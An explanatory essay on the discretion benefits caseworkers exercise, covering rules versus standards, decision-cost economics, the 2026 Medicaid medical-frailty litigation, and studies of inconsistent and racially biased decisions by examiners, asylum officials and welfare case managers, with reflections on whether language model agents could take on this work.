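# Can language model agents exercise the discretion that caseworkers are trusted with?

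## What judgements does a caseworker make when deciding a claim?

Governments run programmes that give money, food, health care or housing to people who meet certain conditions, and someone has to decide who qualifies. Research on these decisions often looks at three American programmes. SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, gives low-income households a monthly allowance for groceries. The federal government and the states jointly fund Medicaid, which is health insurance for people with low incomes. Unemployment insurance pays a temporary income to workers who lose a job through no fault of their own.

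Officials in state and county offices decide most claims. Their titles vary (eligibility worker, examiner, adjudicator), and "caseworker" is the general word for an official who gathers the facts of a claim and then decides it or recommends a decision. A determination is the formal decision on whether a person is eligible. Learning to make determinations well can take years. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) retell the story of a California claims processor who, after 17 years there, still passed questions to senior colleagues because he thought he hadn't been there long enough to answer them.

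Colorado's labour department has piloted AI tools to help its adjudicators, and New Hampshire is testing an AI assistant that collects fuller information at the start of a claim. A language model agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, that a developer has set up to carry out a task in steps, such as reading files, searching for the relevant law, asking questions and acting on the result. Such an agent could in principle go further than these tools and take a claim from application to determination. Whether it could do this well depends on what the work involves, and one small case shows most of what that is.

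Afane and colleagues used a Colorado unemployment insurance claim in their experiment on AI models. An employer cuts a worker's pay from $35 an hour to $25, calls the cut permanent and cites budget constraints. The worker quits within a week of the cut taking effect and claims benefits. The prevailing rate for the job in that area is $32 to $38. Under Colorado's statute, a worker who leaves because of an "unreasonable" reduction in pay should receive full benefits. The agency's guidance to adjudicators also requires the claimant to have objected to the cut and not accepted the new terms. The adjudicator must decide whether the worker is eligible.

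### Rules, standards and open texture

The two main forms of legal test are rules and standards. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule in advance, as with an income limit or a minimum of twenty weeks in work. Whoever applies a standard, such as "good cause", "reasonable efforts" or "unreasonable", decides its content at that point. One provision can contain both. Under the *Voluntary Quit* section of Colorado's SNAP rules, in the Code of Colorado Regulations, people can lose eligibility if they cut back to fewer than thirty hours of work a week "without good cause". Anyone with the timesheets can check the hours, but deciding whether there was good cause requires finding out why the person cut back and judging that reason.

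The difference is less sharp than it looks, because it is not always clear what an ordinary word covers. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Deduction cannot settle the debatable cases, because it is unclear whether the premise applies to them, so Hart wrote that "someone must take the responsibility of deciding".

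This property is usually called open texture, a term Hart later took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. A word or phrase with open texture has clear cases but leaves others unsettled. Even "thirty hours a week" has a little open texture, since it is unclear whether time on call counts, and "unreasonable" has a great deal. Halving one worker's pay out of spite is clearly unreasonable, and a cut of fifty cents that a whole workforce accepted in a recession fairly clearly is not. The drop from $35 to $25 lies somewhere between these two cases.

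### What discretion means

Discretion, in the legal sense, is the latitude the law gives an official to choose among outcomes or to judge whether a case meets a standard. Ronald Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, pointed out that people use the word in different senses, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate with examples. A sergeant told to form a team of his most experienced soldiers has discretion in a weak sense, because he must use judgement to apply the standard he was given. A baseball umpire has discretion in another weak sense, because nobody can overturn the call. A sergeant told simply to pick five men has strong discretion, because his orders give no standard for choosing them.

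Like the sergeant looking for experience, the Colorado adjudicator has a standard to apply. It is a statutory test with a list of matters to weigh, so deciding by coin toss would be wrong. The adjudicator does not have the umpire's finality, since a claimant can appeal within the agency and then go to court. Because this discretion is weak, some answers are better than others, and someone assessing a machine in the same job can argue for one of them from the standard. If the discretion were strong, there would be no official answer to compare with, and the assessor could check little beyond whether the machine's choices were consistent.

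Political scientists tend to use the word more broadly. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Michael Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, social workers, judges and other public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial latitude in how they do so. He granted that politicians and senior administrators set benefit levels and categories of eligibility, but argued that the decisions of these "street-level bureaucrats", along with the routines and devices they invent to cope with pressure, "effectively become the public policies they carry out". If Colorado's adjudicators habitually treated any pay cut of more than a fifth as unreasonable, that would in effect be the state's policy for claimants, whatever the legislature intended. Lipsky also thought that society was not prepared to abandon such decisions to "machines and programmed formats".

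A later article, *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management*, criticises Lipsky for paying too little attention to managers, who have considerable discretion of their own. The pay-cut claim is a small example. The statutory provision on pay reductions does not require the claimant to have objected; somebody above the adjudicator chose to add that requirement to the agency's guidance.

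### Five judgements in one claim

An adjudicator deciding the pay-cut claim must first work out which provisions apply. At least three might. One awards full benefits for an unreasonable reduction in pay. Another disqualifies workers who quit because they are dissatisfied with the prevailing rates of pay in their industry. A third awards full benefits after a substantial and unfavourable change in working conditions, and the state's Court of Appeals counted a salary reduction as such a change in *Musgrave v. Eben Ezer Lutheran Institute* (1986). Since $25 is well below the local range, the provision on prevailing rates does not seem to apply.

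Agencies do get this wrong. In *Rulon v. Industrial Commission* (Colorado Court of Appeals, 1986), a supermarket worker had quit after her manager cut her pay by 80 cents an hour. The state's Industrial Commission denied her benefits, reasoning that her new rate was the prevailing one for part-time clerks. The court set the order aside. The worker had testified that she would have accepted the lower rate if it had come when she moved to part-time work as a checker. She quit because of the later cut and the way the store made it, so the provision on pay reductions governed the case. If the $35 worker also applies for SNAP, the same resignation has to pass a separate good-cause test.

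Knowing the right provision does not help much if the file lacks the facts needed to apply it. Colorado's statute requires the agency to consider whether the employer cut pay for all workers in the same class or only for the claimant, whether the others agreed to the cut, the employer's financial condition and the state of the economy. The file contains the employer's remark about budget constraints, but nothing about the other workers or whether the claimant objected.

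Colorado's courts have treated staying on as possible evidence of acceptance. In *Jennings v. Industrial Commission of State of Colorado* (1984), a worker had carried an increased caseload for seven months and taken a pay rise in the meantime, and the court upheld a finding that she had acquiesced. In *Nimmo v. Town of Monument* (1987), a maintenance worker had stayed for six months after losing his supervisory role, but he had also filed a grievance and a lawsuit, and the Colorado Court of Appeals held that he had not accepted the change. Those cases concerned duties rather than pay, but they suggest that someone who leaves within a week has probably not accepted the pay cut. The guidance also requires an objection, however, and a quick resignation does not establish one, because a worker can leave without saying why.

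So a careful adjudicator would contact both sides. This is fact-finding, which means gathering and weighing evidence before a decision. Waiting for their answers before deciding the claim is deferral. Afane and colleagues describe files with gaps as routine: claimants may not know which facts matter in law, employers may characterise events without giving detail, and the two accounts may conflict on the point that decides the claim.

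Suppose the adjudicator learns that the employer cut the whole team's pay by $10, the firm really was losing money, about half the team stayed, and the claimant complained by email on the day of the announcement. Even with all the facts, the adjudicator still has to judge whether the vague term fits. In the claimant's favour, the cut reduced their pay by 29 per cent and left it $7 below the bottom of the local range. In the employer's favour, the firm was in trouble and singled nobody out. The statute assigns no weights to these considerations, and its list is expressly incomplete.

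Judging whether a pay cut is reasonable can involve much more than its size. In the supermarket case, the Colorado Court of Appeals held a cut of only 80 cents unreasonable because the manager had made it over the worker's performance without ever telling her that her performance was a problem. Such notice is not on the statutory list. The court relied instead on the purpose of the scheme, which is to support people who are out of work through no fault of their own, and reasoned that a worker who hears of no complaint has no chance to put it right. This argument fits fairly well with Hart's remark that the soundness of decisions in the penumbra seems to rest on some idea of what the law ought to be.

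Knowing the ordinary English meaning of "good cause" would not be enough to decide a claim, because states apply the term differently. In one decision, the Wisconsin Labor and Industry Review Commission considered whether quitting was a reasonable reaction to what the employer did, so a substantial pay cut gave the worker good cause to quit regardless of the employer's financial difficulties. A Colorado adjudicator has to take such difficulties into account.

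Unemployment insurance pays everyone who qualifies, so the claimant has not yet had to compete with anyone. That may change if the claim fails, the rent goes unpaid, and the former employee ends up at the city's homelessness service. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of help there. Emergency shelter is a place to stay overnight. Transitional housing lasts longer, comes with more support and is scarcer. If two households qualify and only one place is available, an eligibility test can't decide between them, so the caseworker has to rank them.

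Some principle of priority has to come from elsewhere. Pokharel and colleagues note that homelessness services currently put the most vulnerable first, while medical triage often favours whoever stands to gain most from treatment. Each principle comes from a social and political process. Staff in homelessness services typically score each household using a questionnaire on matters such as housing history, health and social support. The score often informs the caseworker's choice without determining it. To the extent that the score leaves the choice open and no other instruction settles it, the caseworker's discretion is close to that of the sergeant who may pick any five.

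The remaining judgement is whether to depart from the wording by making an exception for a case it covers. Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958, asked about a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park. The truck is certainly a vehicle, yet few people would suppose that the park rule was meant to keep out war memorials. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) says Fuller was insisting that the language of a rule could never determine a legal outcome by itself. If Fuller was right, there is no sharp line between interpreting a word and departing from it, because even the plainest reading depends on some view of the rule's purpose. A caseworker still has reason to keep the two apart, because an exception needs its own legal basis, whereas applying a standard is already part of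 the job.

Colorado's unemployment statute has examples on both sides of that line. Losing a shift differential or overtime pay does not count as an unreasonable reduction unless the employer had guaranteed it. If the missing $10 had been a night-shift premium that the employer never guaranteed, the adjudicator could not treat its loss as an unreasonable cut, however hard it was on the worker. The provisions on alcohol and drug treatment give the official more latitude. A worker who drops out of an approved programme is normally disqualified, but the agency may excuse this only if an unrelated illness, an incapacitating injury or a death in the immediate family contributed.

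### Leniency that the law does not allow

An income limit shows where lawful discretion ends. If a SNAP applicant with a sick child has countable income $12 a month over the limit, the caseworker can check whether the applicant has claimed every deduction that the regulations provide, and can consider whether an irregular payment counts as income at all. If the total is still too high, the caseworker has no power to ignore the limit. Recording a smaller figure out of kindness would break the rules, even if everyone in the office sympathised, and so would turning away a qualified claimant for being rude. Lipsky's broader use of "discretion" includes much of this conduct because he was describing what officials manage to do, including police officers who decide whose behaviour to overlook.

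A language model agent's discretion is best tested on decisions where the law leaves a choice. An income limit leaves none, so an agent that waives it has made an error, and refusing to waive it is not evidence that an agent lacks discretion.

A model may make some of these judgements well and others badly. It could know every Colorado provision on quitting and still decide the pay-cut claim without finding out what happened to the other workers. Another model might ask all the right questions and then read "unreasonable" in a way that no Colorado court would accept. The judgements also have to be checked in different ways. A court can rule that an agency applied the wrong provision, as happened in the supermarket worker's case, but there may be no correct answer on record for which of two households should get the one free place. A high score on one of the five judgements is therefore weak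 evidence about the other four, and each needs its own tests.

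## Why are some eligibility rules precise and others left open?

Colorado's legislature could have put a number in its test for an "unreasonable" pay cut, such as a fifth of the worker's pay, which would have made the test easier for adjudicators to apply. Legal theorists have several explanations for why legislatures leave tests like this open, and most depend on who will apply the test and how often.

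### Working out the law before or after the event

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Kaplow (1992) treats the choice between a rule and a standard as a choice about when to do the research and argument that give a law its content. Under a ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour, a court only has to establish the driver's speed. If the law instead bans "excessive" speed, the court must also decide how fast is too fast.

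Whether a precise rule is worth writing therefore depends heavily on how often it will be used. Lawmakers work out a rule's content once, however many people it governs, while officials have to work out a standard's content again in each case, at least until past decisions have settled most of the questions. Millions of households apply for SNAP, and officials can count their incomes in much the same way, so a fixed limit is worth setting. Far fewer people quit over a pay cut, and the cuts have less in common, so there is less reason to write a precise rule for them.

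Kaplow also considered people who want to know the law before they act. The worker whose pay fell from $35 to $25 would have liked to know, before resigning, whether benefits would follow. With a fixed percentage, the worker could have found out in a minute, but with a word like "unreasonable", the worker has to guess or find a lawyer. People are more likely to do what the law requires if they can easily find out what that is. This advantage of rules matters for decisions such as quitting a job, but it matters less when the question is whether someone is ill.

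Kaplow separated the question of how complex a law is from the question of when its content is decided. A rule can have hundreds of branches, and an official can apply a standard by looking at a single fact. Someone who prefers a carefully applied standard to a one-line rule may therefore be objecting to the rule's simplicity rather than to its being set in advance.

The American disability programme has a rule with many branches. The Social Security Administration pays disability benefits to people who cannot do their old job or, given their age, education and work experience, any other substantial work that exists in the national economy. For years the agency relied on vocational experts to testify at individual hearings about the jobs a claimant could do, and similar claimants sometimes got different answers. In 1978 it replaced much of this testimony with a set of tables, usually called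 the grid. An official assesses the heaviest work the claimant can still manage, then finds the row that matches this and the claimant's age, education and past work. Each row gives a decision of "disabled" or "not disabled".

Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid with a back condition and high blood pressure, lost her claim this way. The judge at her hearing found that she could do light work, then applied the grid, which classed her as not disabled. A federal appeals court held that the agency had to identify particular jobs she could do, but the Supreme Court disagreed in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). Campbell was entitled to a hearing on her own abilities, but the agency could decide by a general rule whether the economy contained jobs for people with those abilities.

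The grid turned part of a standard into a rule. Someone still has to judge how much a claimant can lift and how long they can stand, and the tables are not binding where no row describes the claimant accurately, as may happen with a mental illness. Where a row does fit, the cutoffs can be harsh. For a person who can manage only sedentary work, with a high-school education and a history of unskilled jobs, the grid generally gives "not disabled" at 49 and "disabled" at 50. Under the regulations, officials should not apply the age bands mechanically to people very close to a birthday, which restores a little of the judgement that the tables removed.

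### The people a rule gets wrong

Frederick Schauer gave the standard account of this problem in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule rests on a generalisation that holds most of the time. For example, a restaurant bans dogs because dogs tend to annoy the customers. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out well-behaved dogs, and under-inclusive because it lets in noisy customers. An income limit for food assistance has the same two faults. It turns away a family $12 over the limit with high costs that no deduction covers, and it admits someone on a small income whose parents pay the rent.

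An official who ignored the limit and asked directly who needed help could avoid both mistakes, if they judged need well. Schauer's defence of rules starts from the fact that many officials don't. They may be rushed, biased or badly informed, and a rule that fails in a known share of cases can do better than their judgement would. On this view, whether a legal test should be open or closed depends on how far lawmakers should trust the people who will apply it, and the same must apply to machines.

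The choice between rules and standards involves more than accuracy. In *The Justices of Rules and Standards* (1992), an article about the US Supreme Court, Kathleen Sullivan showed that supporters of either can appeal to the same values. Both can seem fair, rules because they stop an official from favouring one applicant over another with the same income, and standards because they allow different treatment for people in different situations. Rules keep decisions with elected lawmakers, while standards make officials weigh competing considerations in the open, where others can criticise their reasoning. Claimants have good reason to want a rule if they fear a hostile caseworker, and a standard if their circumstances are unusual.

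### What a cheap decision would change

A simplified version of the cost comparison fits on one line:

total cost = drafting cost + number of cases × (cost of deciding each case + average cost of error per case)

Error here means any outcome that defeats the purpose of the law, including the correct application of a rule to someone it should not have covered. An average error cost of $60 per case might mean that 6 per cent of cases go wrong, at $1,000 each.

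The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a rule costs $2 million to draft, because officials have to study the likely cases in advance. Each case then costs $50 to decide and an average of $60 in errors, for a total of $110. A standard costs only $200,000 to draft, but each case takes $300 of a caseworker's time and costs an average of $20 in errors, for a total of $320. The rule costs $1.8 million more to draft but saves $210 a case, so it is cheaper overall above about 8,571 cases.

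Now suppose a language model agent can apply the standard for $30 a case. If its errors cost an average of $40 a case, twice as much as the caseworker's, the total is $70 a case. That is less than the $110 under the rule, and the standard was also cheaper to draft, so it is cheaper for any number of cases. If the agent's errors cost $90 a case, the total is $120 a case, and the rule is cheaper above 180,000 cases.

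| Cases decided | Rule, caseworker | Standard, caseworker | Standard, model with $40 of error | Standard, model with $90 of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $2.55m | $1.8m | $0.55m | $0.8m |
| 100,000 | $13m | $32.2m | $7.2m | $12.2m |
| 1,000,000 | $112m | $320.2m | $70.2m | $120.2m |

In a programme with a million claims, drafting costs hardly matter. The agent beats the rule if its errors cost less than about $82 a case. This comparison puts rules at a slight disadvantage, though, because a model could apply them too. If a model applied the rule for $5 a case, with the same $60 of error, the rule would cost $65 a case and, above 360,000 cases, would beat even the more accurate of the two models applying the standard.

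So the case for letting machines apply standards depends on the errors they make, and evidence about that has to come from tests of actual models. Wrongly paying someone costs the treasury money, but someone wrongly refused may lose their home, and two systems with the same average error rate could differ greatly in how often they make each mistake.

In *Law's Cost Disease* (2025), the law professor Abramowicz argued that a large fall in the cost of legal work could change the law itself. The title refers to the economist William Baumol's observation that labour-intensive services tend to become more expensive relative to goods whose production becomes more automated. Televisions, for example, have become cheap compared with handicrafts because output per worker rose much faster in television manufacturing. Economists have usually grouped legal services with handicrafts. Abramowicz treats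 arbitration, class actions and summary judgment as partly ways of coping with the high price of deciding cases, and suggests that still higher prices could push courts towards firmer bright-line rules.

Abramowicz suggested that if AI lowers the cost of deciding cases enough, lawmakers could relax those lines and rely more on standards, which would make the legal system more nuanced. This is the first half of the invented example, where deciding costs little and error stays low. Abramowicz was mostly concerned with courts and lawyers, and acknowledged that trials with live witnesses may resist automation and that society may insist on human judgement anyway. Benefits agencies face a further difficulty because somebody still has to gather the facts of a claim. A model may need only seconds to weigh them, but a doctor's letter takes as long to obtain as it did before.

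### One model, one unpublished rule

Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett went further in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), predicting that machines would end the distinction between rules and standards. Lawmakers would state a broad objective, and software would work out what it requires in each situation and give the person concerned a specific instruction, called a microdirective. The instruction would be clear before anyone acted, like a rule, and would fit the circumstances, like a standard. The Colorado worker could describe the pay cut on the agency's website and learn before resigning whether they would receive benefits. If the answers were good, this would remove both Kaplow's worry about people who cannot predict the law and Schauer's about people whom a blunt rule treats wrongly.

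Some people who expect this sort of technology don't think rules will disappear. Abramowicz cites a 2019 article by Frank Fagan and Saul Levmore, who argued that AI in effect converts a rule into a set of more refined rules, making the legal system more rule-oriented.

There is a strong argument that the same thing happens when a model applies a standard. If a model's weights and instructions are fixed, its answer to every claim is determined before the claim arrives, apart from some randomness in its output. If Colorado used one such model for every pay-cut claim, the state would settle the content of "unreasonable" on the day it installed the software. Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is settled, so this would be a rule. But no legislator would have voted for it, no claimant could look it up, and the agency might not know what it was. The model's mistakes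 might also recur in every similar claim, though they might not affect all claimants equally.

Defenders of microdirectives can reply that benefits offices have always had unwritten rules. Lipsky argued that the habits of street-level bureaucrats become the policy, and nobody publishes those habits either. A model is in some ways easier to examine than a workforce, since an agency could run ten thousand invented pay cuts through it and publish the results. This is a good reply, but the published results would be of little use to claimants if a software update could change the model's decisions overnight. If the agency examined the pattern of decisions, invited comments on it and then froze it, it would have made a rule in more or less the ordinary way, using a model to draft it.

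### The fight over who is "medically frail"

A dispute over Medicaid shows how much can depend on who decides what an open phrase in a rule means, and what data they use. In July 2025 Congress made work a condition of Medicaid for most adults aged 19 to 64 covered under the programme's expansion to people with incomes up to 138 per cent of the federal poverty line. From 1 January 2027 they must show 80 hours a month of work, community service or similar activity, or at least half-time study. *The Medical Frailty Exemption from Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF, counts 44 states that must impose the requirement.

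Congress exempted people who are "medically frail or otherwise [have] special medical needs (as defined by the Secretary)", meaning the Secretary of Health and Human Services. It listed five groups that the phrase includes:

- people who are blind or disabled under the Social Security definition
- people with a substance use disorder
- people with a "disabling" mental disorder
- people with a physical, intellectual or developmental disability that significantly impairs at least one activity of daily living
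- people with a "serious or complex" medical condition

Some of these are much more open than others. The disability grid will have settled the matter for many people in the first group, and a diagnosis seems to settle it for the second. But somebody has to judge whether a mental disorder is disabling or a condition is serious.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicaid, gave its definition in June 2026 in an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force without first inviting comments. Whichever group a person belonged to, their condition had to significantly impair their ability to meet the work requirement, so a diagnosis alone was not enough. In narrower changes, CMS left out people who had been in recovery from a substance use disorder for five years or more, and it described at length what makes a condition serious or complex,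 with features such as frequent monitoring or treatment that carries a risk of serious complications.

When a group of states sued, CMS's *Defendants’ Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) defended the impairment test on legal and policy grounds. The government argued that Congress had delegated the question twice, by letting the Secretary set standards for exclusions in general and define this one in particular. It also argued, in effect, that the states' reading was over-inclusive. Tobacco use disorder is a substance use disorder, so under that reading a smoker who could easily hold a job would escape the requirement. In the government's view, Congress did not mean to protect people who can meet the requirement despite their condition. CMS was also concerned that some states had an incentive to count too many people as frail, and it pointed out that a condition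 may be serious at one stage and manageable at another.

These are sensible reasons for wanting an individual judgement, but the states lacked the information to make one. To spare people paperwork, Congress had directed states to use data they already hold where possible. For medical frailty, that mainly means claims data, the bills that doctors and hospitals submit to Medicaid. The claims for a woman with Crohn's disease, an inflammatory bowel condition, might show four specialist visits and a prescription for a powerful drug. They would not show whether she can stand at a till for a whole shift, or whether she keeps a firm's accounts from home without much difficulty. Someone who has just applied may have no claims on file.

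KFF reports that CMS suggested workarounds, such as algorithms that score the severity of a condition from claims data, or lists of diagnosis codes combined with records of hospital use. CMS left the exact process to the states and set no severity threshold, explaining that it "would be incredibly difficult to set one standard", so each state would have had to choose its own cut-off. The regulation called for a judgement about each person's capacity, but a state that relied on a score would have been applying its own rule instead. It would also have had a reason to set the cut-off high, because CMS could audit its list of conditions and penalise it for exempting people on weak evidence.

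States could have asked doctors instead, but that had gone badly in New Hampshire. Under an earlier work requirement, the state asked providers to confirm that patients were unable to work, and KFF notes that primary care providers often resisted signing the forms. Doctors also have a financial interest in their patients staying insured, since Medicaid pays them. The American Medical Association (2026) told the court that physicians, patients and health systems in Massachusetts might face "substantial operational disruption". States also faced the cost of reprogramming. *Trump's Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems* (Pradhan and Liss, 2026) reports that health experts and advocates for people on low incomes said the regulation upended months of work on states' eligibility systems.

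The government had answers to some of this. Anyone the data missed could ask the state to consider them individually, and states could accept a person's own statement about their health, though from 2028 only once per enrolment period. These options would have helped people who knew to ask, but would not have defined for caseworkers how impaired someone had to be.

Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia brought the case before Richard Stearns, a federal judge in Boston. In July he declined to suspend the regulation (Stearns, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*). He found that the states had not shown that the harm would be irreparable, partly because the federal government had promised to pay 90 per cent of the cost of building the new systems. He did not rule on the merits, saying that the case raised "difficult issues" about how much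 interpretive authority Congress had given the Secretary.

On 29 October 2026 Stearns ruled against the impairment test on the ground that Congress had not delegated to the executive the task of deciding who is too frail to meet the requirement (Law360, *Judge Rejects Extra Hurdle For Medicaid Frailty Exemption*). He vacated the test nationwide and paused federal enforcement on frailty decisions in the suing states for the first six months (Henderson, *Judge Strikes Down Rule Narrowing Medically Frail Exemption*, 2026). An economist said the ruling might preserve coverage for people who are "sick but they're not quite sick enough" (MPR News, *Judge blocks Trump administration's Medicaid rule forcing sick recipients to prove frailty*, 2026). As of 12 November, the government had not said whether it would appeal, and a separate challenge was pending in Maryland.

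The ruling removed the question that was hardest to answer from claims data, but it did not turn the exemption into a precise rule. States still have to decide which mental disorders are disabling and which conditions are serious or complex. Stearns also upheld the limit on old evidence, so a state cannot rely on a claim from more than 12 months ago, even for a lifelong illness. A person who has managed such an illness without seeing a doctor for a year may have to prove it again.

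On 13 November, CMS offered states a "hold harmless" period until 30 June 2027. KFF's *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026) explains that states that accept must still check who meets the work requirement and who is exempt, but can delay refusing or removing otherwise eligible people who fail to show that they comply. States have until 11 December to choose, according to Inquisitr's *CMS lets states delay Medicaid coverage losses over work rule* (2026), which cites Politico. By 20 November, four states planned to accept, including Connecticut and California, according to Casolo's *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement* (2026). For up to six months, those states will be deciding who is medically frail without cutting off anyone they judge well enough to work, which would make it an unusually safe time to compare a model's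 answers with those of caseworkers.

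## How well have caseworkers used their discretion, and what happened where it was removed?

Comparing a model's answers with caseworkers' answers is informative only if we know how good the caseworkers' answers are. Approval rates alone do not show this, because an examiner who approves half of her disability claims may be generous, or she may work near a closed coal mine where many applicants have lung disease.

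Some agencies give each new claim to whichever official is next in line, which happens to let researchers tell these explanations apart. Over a few hundred claims, officials in the same office see much the same mixture of strong and weak cases. If one approves twice as many as a colleague, the officials are almost certainly the reason for the difference. Researchers can measure disagreement very precisely this way, but they cannot tell which official is right.

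### Disability examiners

In the American disability insurance programme, which uses the grid, a state examiner makes the first determination. Examiners have no medical training, though they can consult a doctor or psychologist. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) studied about 2.2 million applications that some 8,700 examiners decided in 2005 and 2006. Managers at twelve offices told the researchers that a computer assigned nearly all cases by rotation. A few, such as urgent claims from terminally ill people, sometimes went to specialists instead, which the researchers could adjust for statistically.

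They assumed that an examiner reads a file roughly like this:

examiner's estimate of severity = actual severity + examiner's own lean

An examiner's tendency to approve or deny claims is the same for every file, so it shows up in their overall approval rate. For each applicant, Maestas and colleagues calculated that rate from the examiner's other cases, so that the applicant's own result could not influence it. If an examiner approved 90 of 250 claims, including this applicant's, the rate is (90 − 1) / (250 − 1), or 35.7 per cent.

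The average rate was 36 per cent, and rates ran from 17 to 64 per cent, leaving out the most extreme 1 per cent at each end. Differences in the mix of cases explained part of the spread within offices, but a good deal remained after the researchers adjusted for them.

An applicant whose examiner had an approval rate 10 percentage points higher was 2.3 points more likely to end up with benefits. The effect is small because appeals reverse many first refusals. About 35 per cent of refused applicants never went before a judge, but three-quarters of those who did appeal eventually won. Maestas and colleagues estimated that, from the strictest examiner to the most lenient, the final result depended on the examiner for 23 per cent of applicants. Another 57 per cent would have received benefits whoever read the file, and 20 per cent never would have. The first decision depended on the examiner for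 60 per cent of applicants.

These figures compare the two ends of the range, but most examiners are near the middle. If the average examiner in each office had decided every claim, about 5 per cent of first decisions would have changed, and only 2 per cent of applicants would have had a different final result. So an agency that replaced its examiners with one perfectly consistent model, as strict as the average examiner, might change few final results through consistency alone.

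That conclusion assumes that examiners differ in how strict they are but otherwise rank cases alike, which the researchers could only partly test. If two examiners each approve 36 claims in 100, but one is easily persuaded by back pain and the other by depression, they could still disagree about dozens of files. Maestas and colleagues did find that examiners who were strict about one type of impairment tended to be strict about others, but they acknowledged that a real test would need a specially designed audit. Examiners may therefore disagree more than their approval rates suggest.

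The applicants whose result depended on the examiner were disproportionately likely to be young, have low past earnings, or be mentally ill. Maestas and colleagues avoided calling these decisions mistakes, because they had shown only that another examiner in the same office would have decided differently. Later earnings records suggest that many of the cases were borderline. Without benefits, employment in this group would have been 28 percentage points higher two years later. The difference was close to zero for those with the most severe impairments and about 50 points for those with the least severe.

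### Asylum officers and judges

Asylum officials often have much less evidence than a medical file provides. An applicant must show a well-founded fear of persecution, and the main evidence may be the applicant's own account, so the official has to decide whether to believe it. Benefits adjudicators face the same difficulty when a worker says she objected to a pay cut and her employer says she didn't.

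Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analysed 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. Offices assigned the cases at random. The researchers compared officials in the same building on applicants of the same nationality, focusing on countries from which many applicants succeed. Their test of consistency was lenient, counting an official as an outlier only if the official's grant rate was more than 50 per cent above or below the local average. Where the average was 40 per cent, any rate between 20 and 60 per cent passed.

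Many asylum officials have used their discretion poorly, deciding similar cases very differently from their colleagues. In one regional office, 60 per cent of the officers were outliers in how often they granted asylum to Chinese applicants, and individual grant rates ran from zero to 68 per cent. In the Miami immigration court, a Colombian applicant had a 5 per cent chance of asylum before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another.

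Poor training does not obviously explain the differences among the officers. They took a five-week course with tests, then had four hours of training every week, and a supervisor reviewed each decision before it went out. Judges' grant rates varied with their gender and their work before appointment. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues expected officials to differ somewhat over whether an applicant was telling the truth, but thought these differences should stay within a fairly narrow range. They expected much less disagreement over whether a true story met the legal test.

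A later analysis of court records, TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, found that the gaps between judges were widening. The remedy is disputed. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended better training and stronger, more independent appeals, but not quotas. WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* describes the response of the immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky, who warned against drastic measures. An agency could equalize its officials' grant rates by ordering them to grant a fixed share of claims, but that would not ensure that they granted the right ones.

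The spread in Miami was much wider than among disability examiners. The institutions differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but it would make sense if officials disagreed more when they rely on testimony instead of medical records and have no grid to decide the last step.

### Race and welfare sanctions in Florida

An experiment in Florida tested whether caseworkers used their discretion more harshly against some groups than others, which would be worse than an examiner being equally strict with everyone.

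Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, or TANF, gives cash to poor families with children and usually requires the parents to take part in work or training. A sanction cuts benefits for breaking the rules, and in Florida it immediately stopped the whole family's payment. Before requesting a sanction, a case manager had to consider whether the client had "good cause", the same open-ended phrase used in the SNAP rules on quitting a job.

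In *Deciding to Discipline* (Houser, 2008), about 95 case managers read two short stories about fictional clients. In one, a mother skips an interview with a house-cleaning service because she has heard that a better job may come up. The researchers randomly varied her name, Emily O'Brien or Lakisha Williams, and whether she had received a sanction two months earlier. In the other, a mother misses a week of assigned work because she no longer trusts her childminder. She is named either Emily O'Brien or Sonya Perez, and she either has one child or has four and is pregnant.

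| Story | Version | White-sounding name | Black- or Hispanic-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped interview | No earlier sanction | 67% | 66% |
| Skipped interview | Earlier sanction | 75% | 97% |
| Missed work | One child | 14% | 39% |
| Missed work | Four children and pregnant | 21% | 47% |

The percentages are the predicted chances that a typical case manager would impose a sanction. In the interview story, the name alone made almost no difference. When the file mentioned an earlier sanction, the client with the Black-sounding name was almost certain to be sanctioned again, and the chance was 22 percentage points higher than for the white client with the same record. In a summary for The Society Pages, Joe Soss, one of the researchers, pointed out that the state's guidelines made both race and past sanctions irrelevant. The law therefore gave case managers no discretion to consider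 either.

White case managers were no harsher than their Black and Hispanic colleagues, and case managers with more than two years' experience sanctioned less often. Only about two dozen people read each version of a story, so the percentages are rough. The researchers therefore checked them against the state's records of real clients. Among people returning to the programme, Black clients with an earlier sanction received a new one at a rate about 29 per cent higher than white clients with no earlier sanction. Hispanic clients were no more likely than white clients to receive a sanction, however many children they had. The published article, *Deciding to discipline* (Schram, Soss and colleagues, 2009), therefore describes the results as consistent for Black clients and mixed for Latinas.

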